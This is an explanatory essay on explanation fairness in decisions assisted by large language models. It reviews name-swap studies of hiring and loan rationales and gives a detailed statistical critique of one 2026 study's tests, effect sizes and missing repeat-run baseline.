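# Explanation fairness and decision fairness in decisions assisted by large language models

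## What is explanation fairness, and how does it differ from decision fairness?

Explanation fairness requires that people with the same relevant facts and the same decision get equally good explanations, whatever their group. An explanation here is the text offered as the reasons for a decision, whether or not it reflects how the decision came about. Decision fairness, which researchers have studied far more, requires that people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decisions. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. Explanation fairness has become a practical question because organisations use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to help screen job applicants, assess loans and grade essays, and the same models often write the explanations.

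Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with two hypothetical job applicants who have identical qualifications. One has a stereotypically White male name and the other a stereotypically Black female name, and the system rejects both. The man's explanation identifies a lack of leadership experience in cross-departmental teams and recommends reconsidering him once he has gained it. The woman's reads "This candidate does not appear to meet the current requirements." Comparing the outcomes would reveal no disparity, since both applicants were rejected. But only the man knows what to work on before applying again, or what to dispute if the employer misread his résumé. Veldanda uses the example to introduce an experiment on whether language models produce such differences in explanations.

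Researchers studied explanation fairness before language models wrote decision letters. In research on conventional classifiers, an explanation was usually a set of numbers, such as SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature raised or lowered a prediction. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and give a hypothetical example in which two loan applicants with the same finances are both approved, but the model's explanation counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) traces unequal outcomes to bias in the data and unfairness in the model's process, and shows that these can add up or cancel out. When they cancel out, outcomes are equal even though the process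 is unfair, so an auditor can't detect the unfairness from outcome figures alone.

### Who writes the reasons, and who reads them

Language models are used in such decisions in at least three ways. In the simplest, the model both decides and explains. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models this way. Each acted as a recruiter, a loan officer or an admissions officer, and returned a yes or no along with its reasoning.

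In other cases, another system or a person makes the decision. For example, a credit-scoring program or a manager refuses an applicant, and the language model receives the outcome and the file and drafts the letter. Veldanda's prompts each state the decision and ask only for a justification. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which is about models that account for human choices, describes a similar set-up as a predictor followed by a narrator. It warns that the narrator's reasons can sound right without reflecting what produced the choice. A model in this position cannot make the decision unfair, because the decision has already been made, so any inequality it adds is in the text.

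A model can also summarise a résumé or draft a rationale before a person makes a decision based on that text. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines résumé summaries in automated hiring, using synthetic résumés that the researchers matched to job postings and copied into versions differing only in the applicant's full name. The wording matters much more when the text comes before the decision. If a hypothetical summary called an applicant "competent" under one name and "outstanding" under another, the difference could affect the decision.

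Different readers want different things from an explanation. The person affected wants to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. An auditor, who may be a regulator or the company's own compliance staff, reads explanations across many cases to judge whether the decisions were proper. A reference to an internal scoring criterion may be enough for the auditor but meaningless to the person affected.

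A language model's rationale may also sway the human decision-maker who reads it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of candidate answers to commonsense questions. Their ratings changed when they read arguments written by a language model, and a mix of arguments for and against an answer produced ratings between those produced by either kind alone. Other language models' ratings also shifted, which matters when a second model screens applicants. These results are a reason to worry about rationales in hiring, but the task is too different from hiring to provide an estimate of their effect there.

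### Two factors

Write *x* for the relevant facts about a person, *a* for the person's group, *d* for the decision and *e* for the explanation. The probability that a system produces a particular decision together with a particular explanation splits, by the ordinary rule for joint probabilities, into two factors:

p(d, e | x, a) = p(d | x, a) × p(e | d, x, a)

The decision factor, p(d | x, a), is the probability of decision *d* given the facts *x* and the group *a*. Decision fairness requires this probability to stay the same when *a* changes and *x* does not. The explanation factor, p(e | d, x, a), is the probability of a particular text *e* given the decision, the facts and the group. Explanation fairness constrains only this factor. A workable definition uses a measure of quality, such as the number of specific reasons in the letter, and requires that its average not depend on *a* once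 *x* and *d* are fixed. Requiring identical distributions of text would be too strict, because letters to Ms Khan and Mr Smith will differ at least in names and pronouns.

Suppose a hypothetical model rejects 70 percent of applicants with a certain record in each of two groups, A and B. Of those rejected, 80 percent in group A get a letter naming the missing experience, compared with 40 percent in group B. So 56 percent of these applicants in group A (0.7 × 0.8) are rejected with a useful reason, compared with 28 percent in group B (0.7 × 0.4). A check on decisions alone would miss this gap and pass the system because the rejection rates are equal.

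Nothing in the arithmetic ties the factors together, so either requirement can hold while the other fails. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Decision fairness | Explanation fairness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | An employer rejects two equally qualified applicants and tells both which experience is missing |
| Holds | Fails | The employer rejects both but tells only one of them which experience is missing |
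| Fails | Holds | A lender refuses group B more often on the same finances, but every refused applicant gets an equally specific letter |
| Fails | Fails | The lender refuses group B more often, and its letters to refused applicants in group B are vaguer |

The explanation factor holds the decision fixed, which matters because people who get a loan and people who do not should receive different letters. If a lender refuses group B more often than group A, the two groups' letters will differ on average, even when letters with the same outcome are equally good. Comparing refusal letters only with other refusal letters keeps an unfair decision from being counted again as an unfair explanation. Popoola and Sheppard's more general invariance condition compares explanations among people with the same relevant facts, without holding the decision fixed.

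The closest published work to this argument is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which studies language models that judge the quality of text summaries. It sets one condition for the judge's ranking and another for measurable properties of its explanation. Both should stay the same when only irrelevant labels change. For cases where the verdict did not change, the paper also measures how much the explanation did, by converting each explanation into a vector of numbers and taking the distance between the two. The labels told the judge, truly or falsely, what kind of software had written a summary, so the results have no direct bearing on sex or race, but the same method can be applied with a name in place of the label. The distance measures how much two explanations differ, but not which of them is worse.

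Unequal decisions can also come with similar-looking reasons. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting a man's name, title and pronouns on the same résumé raised some models' salary estimates but rarely made a significant difference to the warmth or assertiveness of the written rationale.

### When the reasoning comes first

Many current models write out their reasoning, *r*, before they answer, which changes the order of the factors: p(r, d | x, a) = p(r | x, a) × p(d | r, x, a). The reasoning can therefore influence the decision. Even if the decision step treats all groups alike given the same reasoning, a group will be rejected more often if the reasoning about its members focuses more on weaknesses.

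Arcuschin and colleagues report a similar pair of loan decisions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two applications with the same financial details, differing only in one sentence about religious affiliation. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response, but approved the loan in the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions slightly more often, by 3.7 percentage points. The pair does not establish that the framing of the ratio caused the decision, since a model may lean towards an answer and then write reasons to fit.

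*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) found social stereotypes significantly more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers. The same doubt applies to this result, because the stereotyped text may cause the wrong answer, or a model already heading for a wrong answer may produce stereotyped text.

Asking a model for reasons can change what it decides. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested language models on risky choices, asking them for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. Conversational models changed their choices depending on the explanation requested, while more than half of the models built for step-by-step reasoning stayed stable. If a deployed system has to give reasons, an auditor who tests it without asking for them may therefore see different behaviour.

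### Why explanations have room to differ

A letter explaining a decision carries far more information than the decision to accept or reject, which is one bit. If the letter makes ten points and each has two acceptable phrasings, there are 1,024 possible letters. With twenty points, there are more than a million. The model writes the letter word by word, and each word depends on everything in the prompt, including the name at the top. Almost all of this variation is harmless, but a letter can be slightly colder or leave out a reason while the decision stays the same. A developer who measures only outcomes won't detect these differences.

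Tests of decisions alone are still common. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) builds pairs of applicant profiles for real job postings, identical in education, employment history, age and gender, and gives one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. An extension adds 48,048 pairs that contrast men with women. The researchers compare the model's scores within each pair. This design suits their question, but the result would be the same even if the model gave unequal reasons for the two scores in every pair.

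Because explanations can vary, they could differ systematically between groups. But generated texts also vary when the prompt stays the same, so experiments are needed to test whether any of the variation is related to group membership.

### Faithfulness is a separate matter

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the decision. Explanations can be equally unfaithful for everyone. For example, a lender's model might rely heavily on postcodes while the lender sends every refused applicant a clear, courteous letter about income. All the letters mislead, but no group gets a worse one. Accurate explanations can still be unfair if one group gets them in plain language and another gets them in jargon. Unfaithfulness also becomes a fairness problem when accuracy differs between groups, because the groups with less accurate explanations get worse ones. Veldanda asks whether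 unfaithfulness affects some groups more than others.

The pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues shows why an auditor needs both ideas. The applications differed only in religion, yet neither response cited religion as a reason. In that respect, the two explanations were equally unfaithful, and a reader who compared only how openly they mentioned religion would have found no difference.

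The same explanation may serve some people better than others. If two refused applicants receive the same page of banking terms, the one who works in finance will find it more useful. Popoola and Sheppard treat the ability to understand an explanation and act on it as a separate requirement, and say that no existing metric captures it. Differences in wording are also not necessarily unjust. Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *Auditing Biases*, define explanation bias and explanation unfairness separately because they think bias in an explanation is sometimes desirable.

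### The name-swap test and what a name signals

Researchers rely heavily on the name-swap test to look for either kind of unfairness. They change only the name or group label in a prompt and compare the outputs. The design comes from field experiments on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. The comparison can be tighter with a language model, because a researcher can submit the same file under both names without the duplication being noticed, as it would be by an employer.

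The main weakness is that a name can signal social class as well as race or ethnicity. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 11,530 people in the United States about their perceptions of 1,000 names. Respondents assumed that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Stating the person's degree did not remove the perceived class gap between Black and White names, though an Ivy League degree made it much smaller.

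Names also suggest age. In a survey reported in *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020), people put the average Deloris at 67 and the average Cayden at 16. They also took the Black-sounding names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment to belong to younger people than the White-sounding ones. What a name suggests can vary by country. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) notes that in Germany the name Kevin suggests a lower social class. In a survey by Alisia Bauer and Anna Zamberlan, summarised in LMU Munich's *Beware of names* (2026), respondents in Italy and the United States gave minority-sounding names a lower social status, while respondents in Germany did not.

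How much this spoils the test depends on whether the reader acts on the extra signals in a name, and the evidence on human readers conflicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers were inferring social class. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017) reanalysed an experiment on legislators and found no evidence that signals of class or political resources affected their replies. But *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) reports that US state legislators' replies did vary with the status a name suggested, even within a racial category.

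Language models also respond to what names suggest about age and class. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, found that six models favoured older-sounding names for senior roles. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, and seven rated elite surnames significantly higher than common ones. However, when the same models scored otherwise identical applicants, five showed no difference larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. These results are reassuring about decisions, but a class signal too weak to change a score might still affect the wording of an explanation.

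A name can also be too weak a signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by signaling a user's race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. With names, the models' answers shifted in almost the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of about 0.99). Dialect and explicit labels often produced gaps between the groups, and different cues sometimes pointed in opposite directions. A name-swap test that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the groups alike.

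A positive result shows that the model treats people with these names differently, but cannot by itself establish whether race, class or age is the reason. Showing the difference is enough for many purposes. Veldanda argues that a systematic gap between names matters in deployment whatever its cause, because the applicant named Lakisha still receives the less detailed explanation. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to attribute the gap to one protected attribute or remove its cause.

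## What did the first direct test of language-model justifications find?

Bairy and Schwammberger proposed auditing language-model explanations for social bias by using controlled scenarios, scoring several aspects of the text and comparing models. Veldanda's May 2026 study appears to be the first such test with the decision fixed in advance. It reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, but the statistics behind that result would look much the same if a person's group had no effect on the explanations. The figures on who received the longer or fuller explanation are more informative, but they give much weaker evidence of disparity.

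### The design

Veldanda adapted 80 scenario templates from three existing collections of bias tests, with 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit assessment and legal judgment. Each template yields one pair of prompts for a name-swap test. Race varies in 29 templates, gender in 21, age in 15 and religion in 8. The other 7 are intersectional, meaning they vary more than one attribute.

Every prompt states the outcome. The employer has rejected or shortlisted the applicant, the hospital has classed the patient as standard or urgent, the lender has refused or approved the loan, or the court has assigned a risk level. Any difference between the paired texts therefore comes from the explanation factor, p(e | d, x, a).

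The prompts went to five models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. Each model produced one pair of explanations for each of the 80 templates, for a total of 400 pairs. Veldanda ran every model at temperature 0, so that it always picked the most probable next token (a word or word fragment), and capped each response at 512 tokens.

### Five dimensions and eight measures

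Veldanda divides explanation fairness into five dimensions and scores them with eight automatic measures, none of which needs access to a model's internals.

**Length and detail.** One measure is the word count, and the other is meant to count distinct reasons. For the second, software converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups sentences with similar embeddings and counts the groups. A sentence that gives two reasons therefore counts once, and a polite closing line can count as a reason. In the hiring scenarios, Qwen3's paired explanations differed by almost nine groups on average. Few rejections rest on that many reasons, so the measure probably reflects how many different sentences a text contains.

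**Sentiment.** VADER, a rule-based program designed for social media posts, scores each text from -1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

**Hedging.** The hedging density score adds up the hedging words and phrases in an explanation, each multiplied by a weight, and divides by the explanation's length in words:

HDS(e) = Σ w(h) × count(h, e) / |e|

Here *h* is a phrase on Veldanda's list, w(h) is its weight and |e| is the word count. Phrases such as "uncertain", "unclear" and "insufficient" have a weight of 3. "Might", "perhaps" and "appears to" have a weight of 2, and "usually", "often" and "may" have a weight of 1.

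**Sensitivity to the decision.** Veldanda asks the same model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts and compares the two texts:

EFP = 1 − cos(embedding of the explanation, embedding of the opposite explanation)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a score near 0 means that the model wrote almost the same thing for both outcomes. EFP stands for "explanation faithfulness proxy", and Veldanda describes it as a heuristic. If two groups have similar scores, the measure can't distinguish explanations that are equally responsive to the decision from ones that are equally generic. A more basic problem is that the prompt supplied the decision, so the model had no decision process of its own to report faithfully. The score measures how much the text changes with the stated outcome, rather than faithfulness.

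**Complexity.** The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text from its sentence length and syllables per word. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total, a ratio that tends to fall as texts get longer. The last measure is the share of a text's words that appear on its domain's list of about 25 technical terms, such as "collateral" and "underwriting" for credit.

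Two invented explanations show how the scoring works. Suppose that a model writes this about applicant A:

> The applicant meets the technical requirements but has never led a team across departments, which this senior role usually requires.

It writes this about applicant B:

> The applicant's experience appears to be insufficient for this role.

A's explanation has 20 words and one hedge, "usually", so its hedging density is 1/20 = 0.05. B's has 10 words and two hedges, "appears to" and "insufficient", for a density of (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5. B's explanation is shorter and more hedged, so the signed differences, B minus A, are -10 words and +0.45 in hedging density. The absolute differences are 10 words and 0.45, and they would be the same if A and B swapped explanations.

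The example also shows a weakness in the word list. "Insufficient" has the same weight as "uncertain", although a lender that cites insufficient income is giving a firm reason. Without "insufficient", B's score would fall to 0.2.

### The headline results

For each pair and each measure, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two scores. The table gives the mean of these differences over all pairs and Cohen's d, which here is that mean divided by the standard deviation of the absolute differences.

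| Measure | Mean gap | Median gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.46 |
| Number of reasons (sentence groups) | 3.74 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment | 0.364 | 0.078 | 0.68 |
| Hedging density | 0.0096 | 0.0059 | 0.81 |
| Change when the decision is reversed (EFP) | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.57 |
| Reading grade | 2.03 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Word variety | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.59 |
| Domain terms | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.77 |

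The differences were statistically significant on all eight measures, with p-values of about 10^-62 or smaller. By the usual convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so Veldanda classes the gaps in reading grade and hedging as large. The gaps also varied widely between models. Qwen3 32B's paired explanations differed by 74.0 words on average, compared with 12.6 words for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

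### Why the p-values do not show group bias

The p-values and d values in the table can't show that any group is worse off, because they are computed from absolute differences, and |A − B| equals |B − A|. If someone tossed a coin for each of the 400 pairs to decide which explanation to label "group A" and which "group B", these statistics would all stay the same.

Veldanda used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which normally works on differences that can be positive or negative. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If neither group tends to score higher, the positive and negative differences should balance, so the null hypothesis in SciPy, the software library Veldanda used, is that the differences are distributed symmetrically about zero. The absolute differences Veldanda tested are never negative, so they can't be symmetric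 about zero unless they are all zero. The test was therefore bound to reject the null hypothesis unless the paired texts were nearly always identical on a measure.

It is even possible to work out the p-value without seeing the data, though Veldanda does not do so. With *n* non-zero differences, all positive, the sum of the positive ranks is n(n+1)/2. Under the null hypothesis its expected value is half of that, n(n+1)/4, and its standard deviation is √(n(n+1)(2n+1)/24). The number of standard deviations between the observed and expected sums is therefore

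z = √(1.5n(n+1)/(2n+1))

For 400 pairs, the observed sum is 80,200, the expected sum is 40,100 and the standard deviation is about 2,314. This gives z = 17.3 and a one-sided p-value of about 1.4 × 10^-67. The formula uses only the number of pairs, not the content of the explanations, apart from a small adjustment when several gaps are exactly the same size. Multiplying every gap by 100 would not change the result.

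Veldanda then corrected for having run eight tests, using the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests divided by its rank from the smallest. When four tests tie for the smallest p-value, the multiplier is 8/4, and 1.4 × 10^-67 becomes 2.7 × 10^-67. This is exactly the value Veldanda reports for sentiment, reading grade, word variety and EFP. (Four failed requests left only 396 pairs for EFP, but its reported p-value is the one that 400 pairs would produce.)

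The other p-values are larger mainly because the test discards pairs with identical scores. For domain terms, discarding a single pair would leave 399 and give a p-value of 2.0 × 10^-67. This is the fifth smallest of the eight p-values, so it is multiplied by 8/5, which gives 3.2 × 10^-67, again matching the reported figure. In effect, these p-values reflect how many pairs of texts differed on a measure.

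### What the effect sizes measure

Cohen's d doesn't measure the size of the disparities either when it is calculated as the mean of the absolute differences divided by their standard deviation. If every difference doubles, the mean and the standard deviation both double, and d stays the same. Yet Veldanda treats d as the main evidence of how large the disparities are.

Random noise alone produces a large d. If the signed differences were normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the groups would not differ on average. The absolute differences would still have a mean of 0.798σ and a standard deviation of 0.603σ, so d would be 0.798/0.603 = 1.32. Every value Veldanda reports for the full set of pairs is lower.

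The lower values come from a minority of pairs with very large gaps, which raise the standard deviation more than the mean, so they don't mean that the models did better than noise. Length has the smallest d of the eight measures, 0.46, although its average gap is 30 words. Hedging has a "large" d of 0.81, but its average gap of 0.0096 is about one extra "might" in a 200-word explanation.

The same problem affects the comparison of attributes. Religion has the highest average d (0.82) and gender the lowest (0.65). But in Veldanda's count of which attribute fares worst on each of the eight measures, gender is worst on three, making it one of the two attributes with the most disparity, and religion is worst on none. The count presumably uses the raw size of the gaps, because religion has the highest d on two of those measures.

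Statisticians have documented a similar problem in tests of conventional classifiers. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that many common summaries of the disparity between groups are too high on average, because random error in each group's score adds to the apparent gap. For the variance between groups, they show that

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

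If a classifier is equally accurate for every group, the true variance between groups is zero, but sampling variance still looks like a disparity. In a standard income dataset, the usual estimates showed significant disparities that were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for sampling variance. A larger sample helps in their setting by making each group's score more precise. It would not help with Veldanda's averages, because each gap comes from only two texts, and collecting more pairs doesn't shrink the gap within any pair.

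Absolute differences can still be useful when compared with a baseline. If changing the name altered an explanation more than rerunning the same prompt did, that would show that the model was responding to the name, even if no group was consistently worse off. Veldanda's study has no such baseline.

One of its results hints that much of the variation may have little to do with group membership. Prompts that changed two attributes produced gaps no larger than prompts that changed one, and the averages were within 5 percent of each other on six of the eight measures. This would be expected if any small change to a prompt causes similar changes in wording. But Veldanda points out that there were only 35 such pairs, too few to rule out a modest extra effect.

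### Who received the longer explanations?

Veldanda also reports signed differences for five of the eight measures. Signed differences in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. For example, if one pair favours group B by 30 words and another favours group A by 30 words, the average absolute difference is 30 words and the average signed difference is zero.

The table shows three of the five measures. Positive numbers mean the group named first scored higher. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05 on a sign test, which is based only on how often each group scored higher.

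| Comparison | Pairs | Length (words) | Number of reasons | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | -0.46 |
| Racial minority minus White | 145 | -2.2 | +0.44 | -0.14 |
| Older minus younger | 75 | -2.6 | -0.31 | -0.02 |
| Muslim minus Christian | 40 | -14.2 | -1.55* | +0.58* |
| Intersectional minority minus comparison group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.26 |

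No difference in sentiment or domain terms was larger than 0.04, and none was significant. Hedging has one of the two largest values of d, but Veldanda gives no signed differences for it, so readers cannot tell whether any group received more hedged explanations.

Four of the 25 tests were significant at the 0.05 level, where about one would be expected by chance. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, four or more would be significant about 3 percent of the time, which is suggestive. But the tests are not independent. Longer explanations usually contain more sentences, so the two results for women are probably one finding measured twice.

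Veldanda also appears not to have corrected for the number of these tests. The difference in reasons between Muslim and Christian applicants has a p-value of 0.032, which would not be significant after the correction applied to the absolute differences. The difference in length between women and men is also borderline. Women's explanations were longer in 60 percent of 105 pairs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty.

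The samples are also smaller than they look. The 40 pairs on religion come from eight templates, each answered by five models. If something about one template leads several models to write less about the Muslim applicant, the sign test counts each model's pair as separate evidence. A stronger test would use many more templates, or at least treat the template as the unit of analysis.

A few pairs could also account for the average difference for women. A mean difference of 17.3 words over 105 pairs adds up to about 1,800 words, and six pairs with 300-word gaps in the same direction could produce that total. Gaps that large are plausible because Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

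Even if the difference is real, it may not have made women better off. The averages mix favourable and unfavourable decisions, so the extra words could be praise, useful advice or further criticism. Veldanda notes that the longer texts were no more positive in tone.

In the experiment, explanations about women were longer and contained more reasons than those about men. For racial minorities, the differences were small, inconsistent in direction and not significant. These results do not match the example that opens Veldanda's paper, in which a rejected Black woman gets a vaguer explanation than a White man.

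The study could easily have missed a gap of several words, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of race. The published averages imply that the difference in length within a pair typically varies by about 70 words. If the race comparisons vary as much as the rest, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 14 words shorter for minorities to about 10 words longer.

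Explanations of decisions about Muslim applicants contained fewer reasons in 62 percent of pairs and were shorter in 65 percent, although the difference in length was not significant. Veldanda takes this to suggest that the models justified decisions about Muslims less thoroughly, and also warns that the religion sample is small. With only eight scenarios, the finding is still a hypothesis, but it is the result most worth testing again in a larger study.

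### Comparing the models

Veldanda ranked the five models on each measure by absolute difference. Qwen3 32B had the largest difference on five measures, GPT-OSS 120B on two, and Claude Sonnet on reading grade. GPT-4.1 and LLaMA 3.3 70B had the smallest differences overall, and Veldanda calls them the most equitable models in the study.

"Most consistent" would be more accurate. A model that always wrote 12 fewer words about Black applicants would have a smaller average gap than one whose explanations varied by 30 words at random, but only the first would systematically disadvantage a group.

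Still, the models differ substantially in consistency, which matters to anyone choosing a model. Qwen3 accounts for about half of the total gap in length. Without it, the average gap would fall from 30 words to 19.

Some of Qwen3's inconsistency may come from the way Veldanda ran it. By default, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, according to its model page on Hugging Face. Veldanda removed this reasoning before scoring the explanations, but Groq, the service that ran the model, counts reasoning as part of the output. If the reasoning used up most of the 512-token output limit, only a few words of explanation would be left. A small change in the prompt, such as a different name, could then determine whether the model finished its answer.

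Groq's *Reasoning*, a guide to models of this kind, warns that even its default limit of 1,024 tokens may be too low for complex reasoning. It also recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid repetitive or incoherent text, while Veldanda used 0. Groq's *Qwen 3 32B* recommends 0.6 for that model with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. GPT-OSS 120B, which had the second-largest gaps, also reasons before answering. LLaMA 3.3 70B does not, and its gaps were small even though it ran on the same service with the same limit.

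This pattern is consistent with answers being cut short but does not prove it. Counting the responses that reached the limit, or rerunning the two reasoning models with a higher limit, would settle the question. If the short answers were unfinished, the 5.9-fold difference between Qwen3 and LLaMA would reflect the settings at least as much as the models.

### What the study contributes

The design is an advance because it isolates the explanation more cleanly than a test of a whole system can. Other researchers can apply the measures to any model whose text they can read, and the formulas are simple enough to check by hand. With more templates, repeated runs and a primary analysis based on signed differences, researchers could use the same design to answer the question this experiment leaves open.

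Veldanda acknowledges that VADER and the reading-grade formula have weaknesses on specialised and clinical text. The study does not measure factual correctness, because that would require expert labels or known correct answers. An explanation could therefore score well on every measure and still misstate why the lender refused the loan. All the prompts are in English and built from templates, so real case files might produce different results. Because a name signals several things at once, Veldanda does not attribute the gaps to race or religion alone.

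The study then tests two prompt-based remedies and discusses European law. Both parts rely on treating the absolute gaps as disparities between groups.

Veldanda also lists the absence of human ratings as a limitation. Nobody judged which of two explanations was clearer, more respectful or more useful to the person it described. Readers could miss an extra "might" in 200 words, but a missing sentence about how to reapply could matter a great deal. Without readers' judgements, the eight scores don't show which differences matter.

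## How much of a difference is ordinary variation between generated texts?

A language model can write two different explanations for the same person, so two people's explanations would often differ even if the model ignored their names. Researchers can measure this ordinary variation by running the same prompt again and recording how much the outputs differ. Veldanda's experiment lacked this repeat-run baseline. Nghiem and colleagues included one in *Bias in the Tails*, which covers nearly a million résumé summaries. On average, the applicant's name made almost no difference to the text. In three of the four models, large changes in evaluative framing (the wording that judges a person) were more common when the name changed than when it stayed the same, but these changes did not consistently favour any group.

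### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Veldanda's experiment used temperature 0, at which the software picks the highest-scoring next token instead of drawing one at random. This should produce the same text every time.

The same request can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is, as Horace He explains in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers.

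*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences are tiny but can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. Every later token is then based on a different text. In a test by He, a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same.

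Most auditors who use a commercial service can't make that change. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, repeatedly gave language models the same fictional patients and recorded the clinical actions they chose. At temperature 0, three of the four models on the researchers' own computer chose the same actions in every run. A model on a commercial service still chose different actions in 22 of 960 comparisons.

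Likewise, a new name changes the numbers throughout the model's computation, so when two words are almost equally likely, the model may choose a different one even if the name's social meaning plays no part.

### What a baseline can and cannot show

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that changing details that should not have mattered reversed 10.57 percent of the judgements by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10.88 percent of those by DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers reran the prompts unchanged, none of Claude's judgements were reversed, but 9 percent of DeepSeek's were. Most of DeepSeek's reversals could therefore have been ordinary variation, although the two models would look equally biased without this baseline.

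The opposite mistake is to treat a result close to the baseline as proof of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision,

expected disagreement between names = average repeat-run disagreement + (difference in probability)²

Suppose that a model approves an application in 50 percent of runs under one name and 60 percent under another. Two runs under the first name disagree 50 percent of the time, and two runs under the second disagree 48 percent of the time, for an average of 49 percent. A run under the first name and a run under the second disagree 50 percent of the time. The ten-point disadvantage therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one percentage point, because the increase is the square of the difference in approval rates (0.1² = 0.01). Given enough cases, a signed comparison of the approval rates would show the full ten points.

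### Nearly a million summaries

Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 synthetic résumés covering 232 job titles, with task descriptions copied from a US Department of Labor database. They made up to five versions of each résumé by varying the tasks, 5,118 in total, and matched each version to three real job postings. They then put eight names on every version, one for each combination of male or female with White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

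Four models summarised each résumé for each job: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model ran every prompt twice at temperature 0, using a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) each time. This produced 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries.

The prompt required three sentences reporting facts from the résumé and a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience fitted the job. The models had to leave out the name and refer to the applicant as "they", so that pronouns would not add differences. The fourth sentence resembles the reasons in a decision letter, although no one had yet made a decision.

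### Testing the averages

Nghiem and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether names affected length. The test compares the real gap between groups with the gaps that appear when the group labels are shuffled.

In an invented example, a model summarizes each of five résumés twice, once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B. Group B's summary is longer by 3, 1, 2 and 4 words on four résumés and shorter by 1 word on the fifth. The signed differences add up to 9 words, an average of 1.8 per résumé.

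If names have no effect, the two labels on each résumé are interchangeable, and swapping them reverses the sign of that résumé's difference. With five résumés there are 2^5 = 32 arrangements, and 6 of them give a total of at least 9 words in either direction. The p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19, so a gap this large would not be unusual if names had no effect. The test must use signed differences because the absolute differences add up to 11 under every arrangement.

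For eight names, Nghiem and colleagues calculated the average length for each group and measured the spread of the eight averages. They then compared that spread with the spreads from 1,000 shuffles of the eight labels within each set of otherwise identical prompts.

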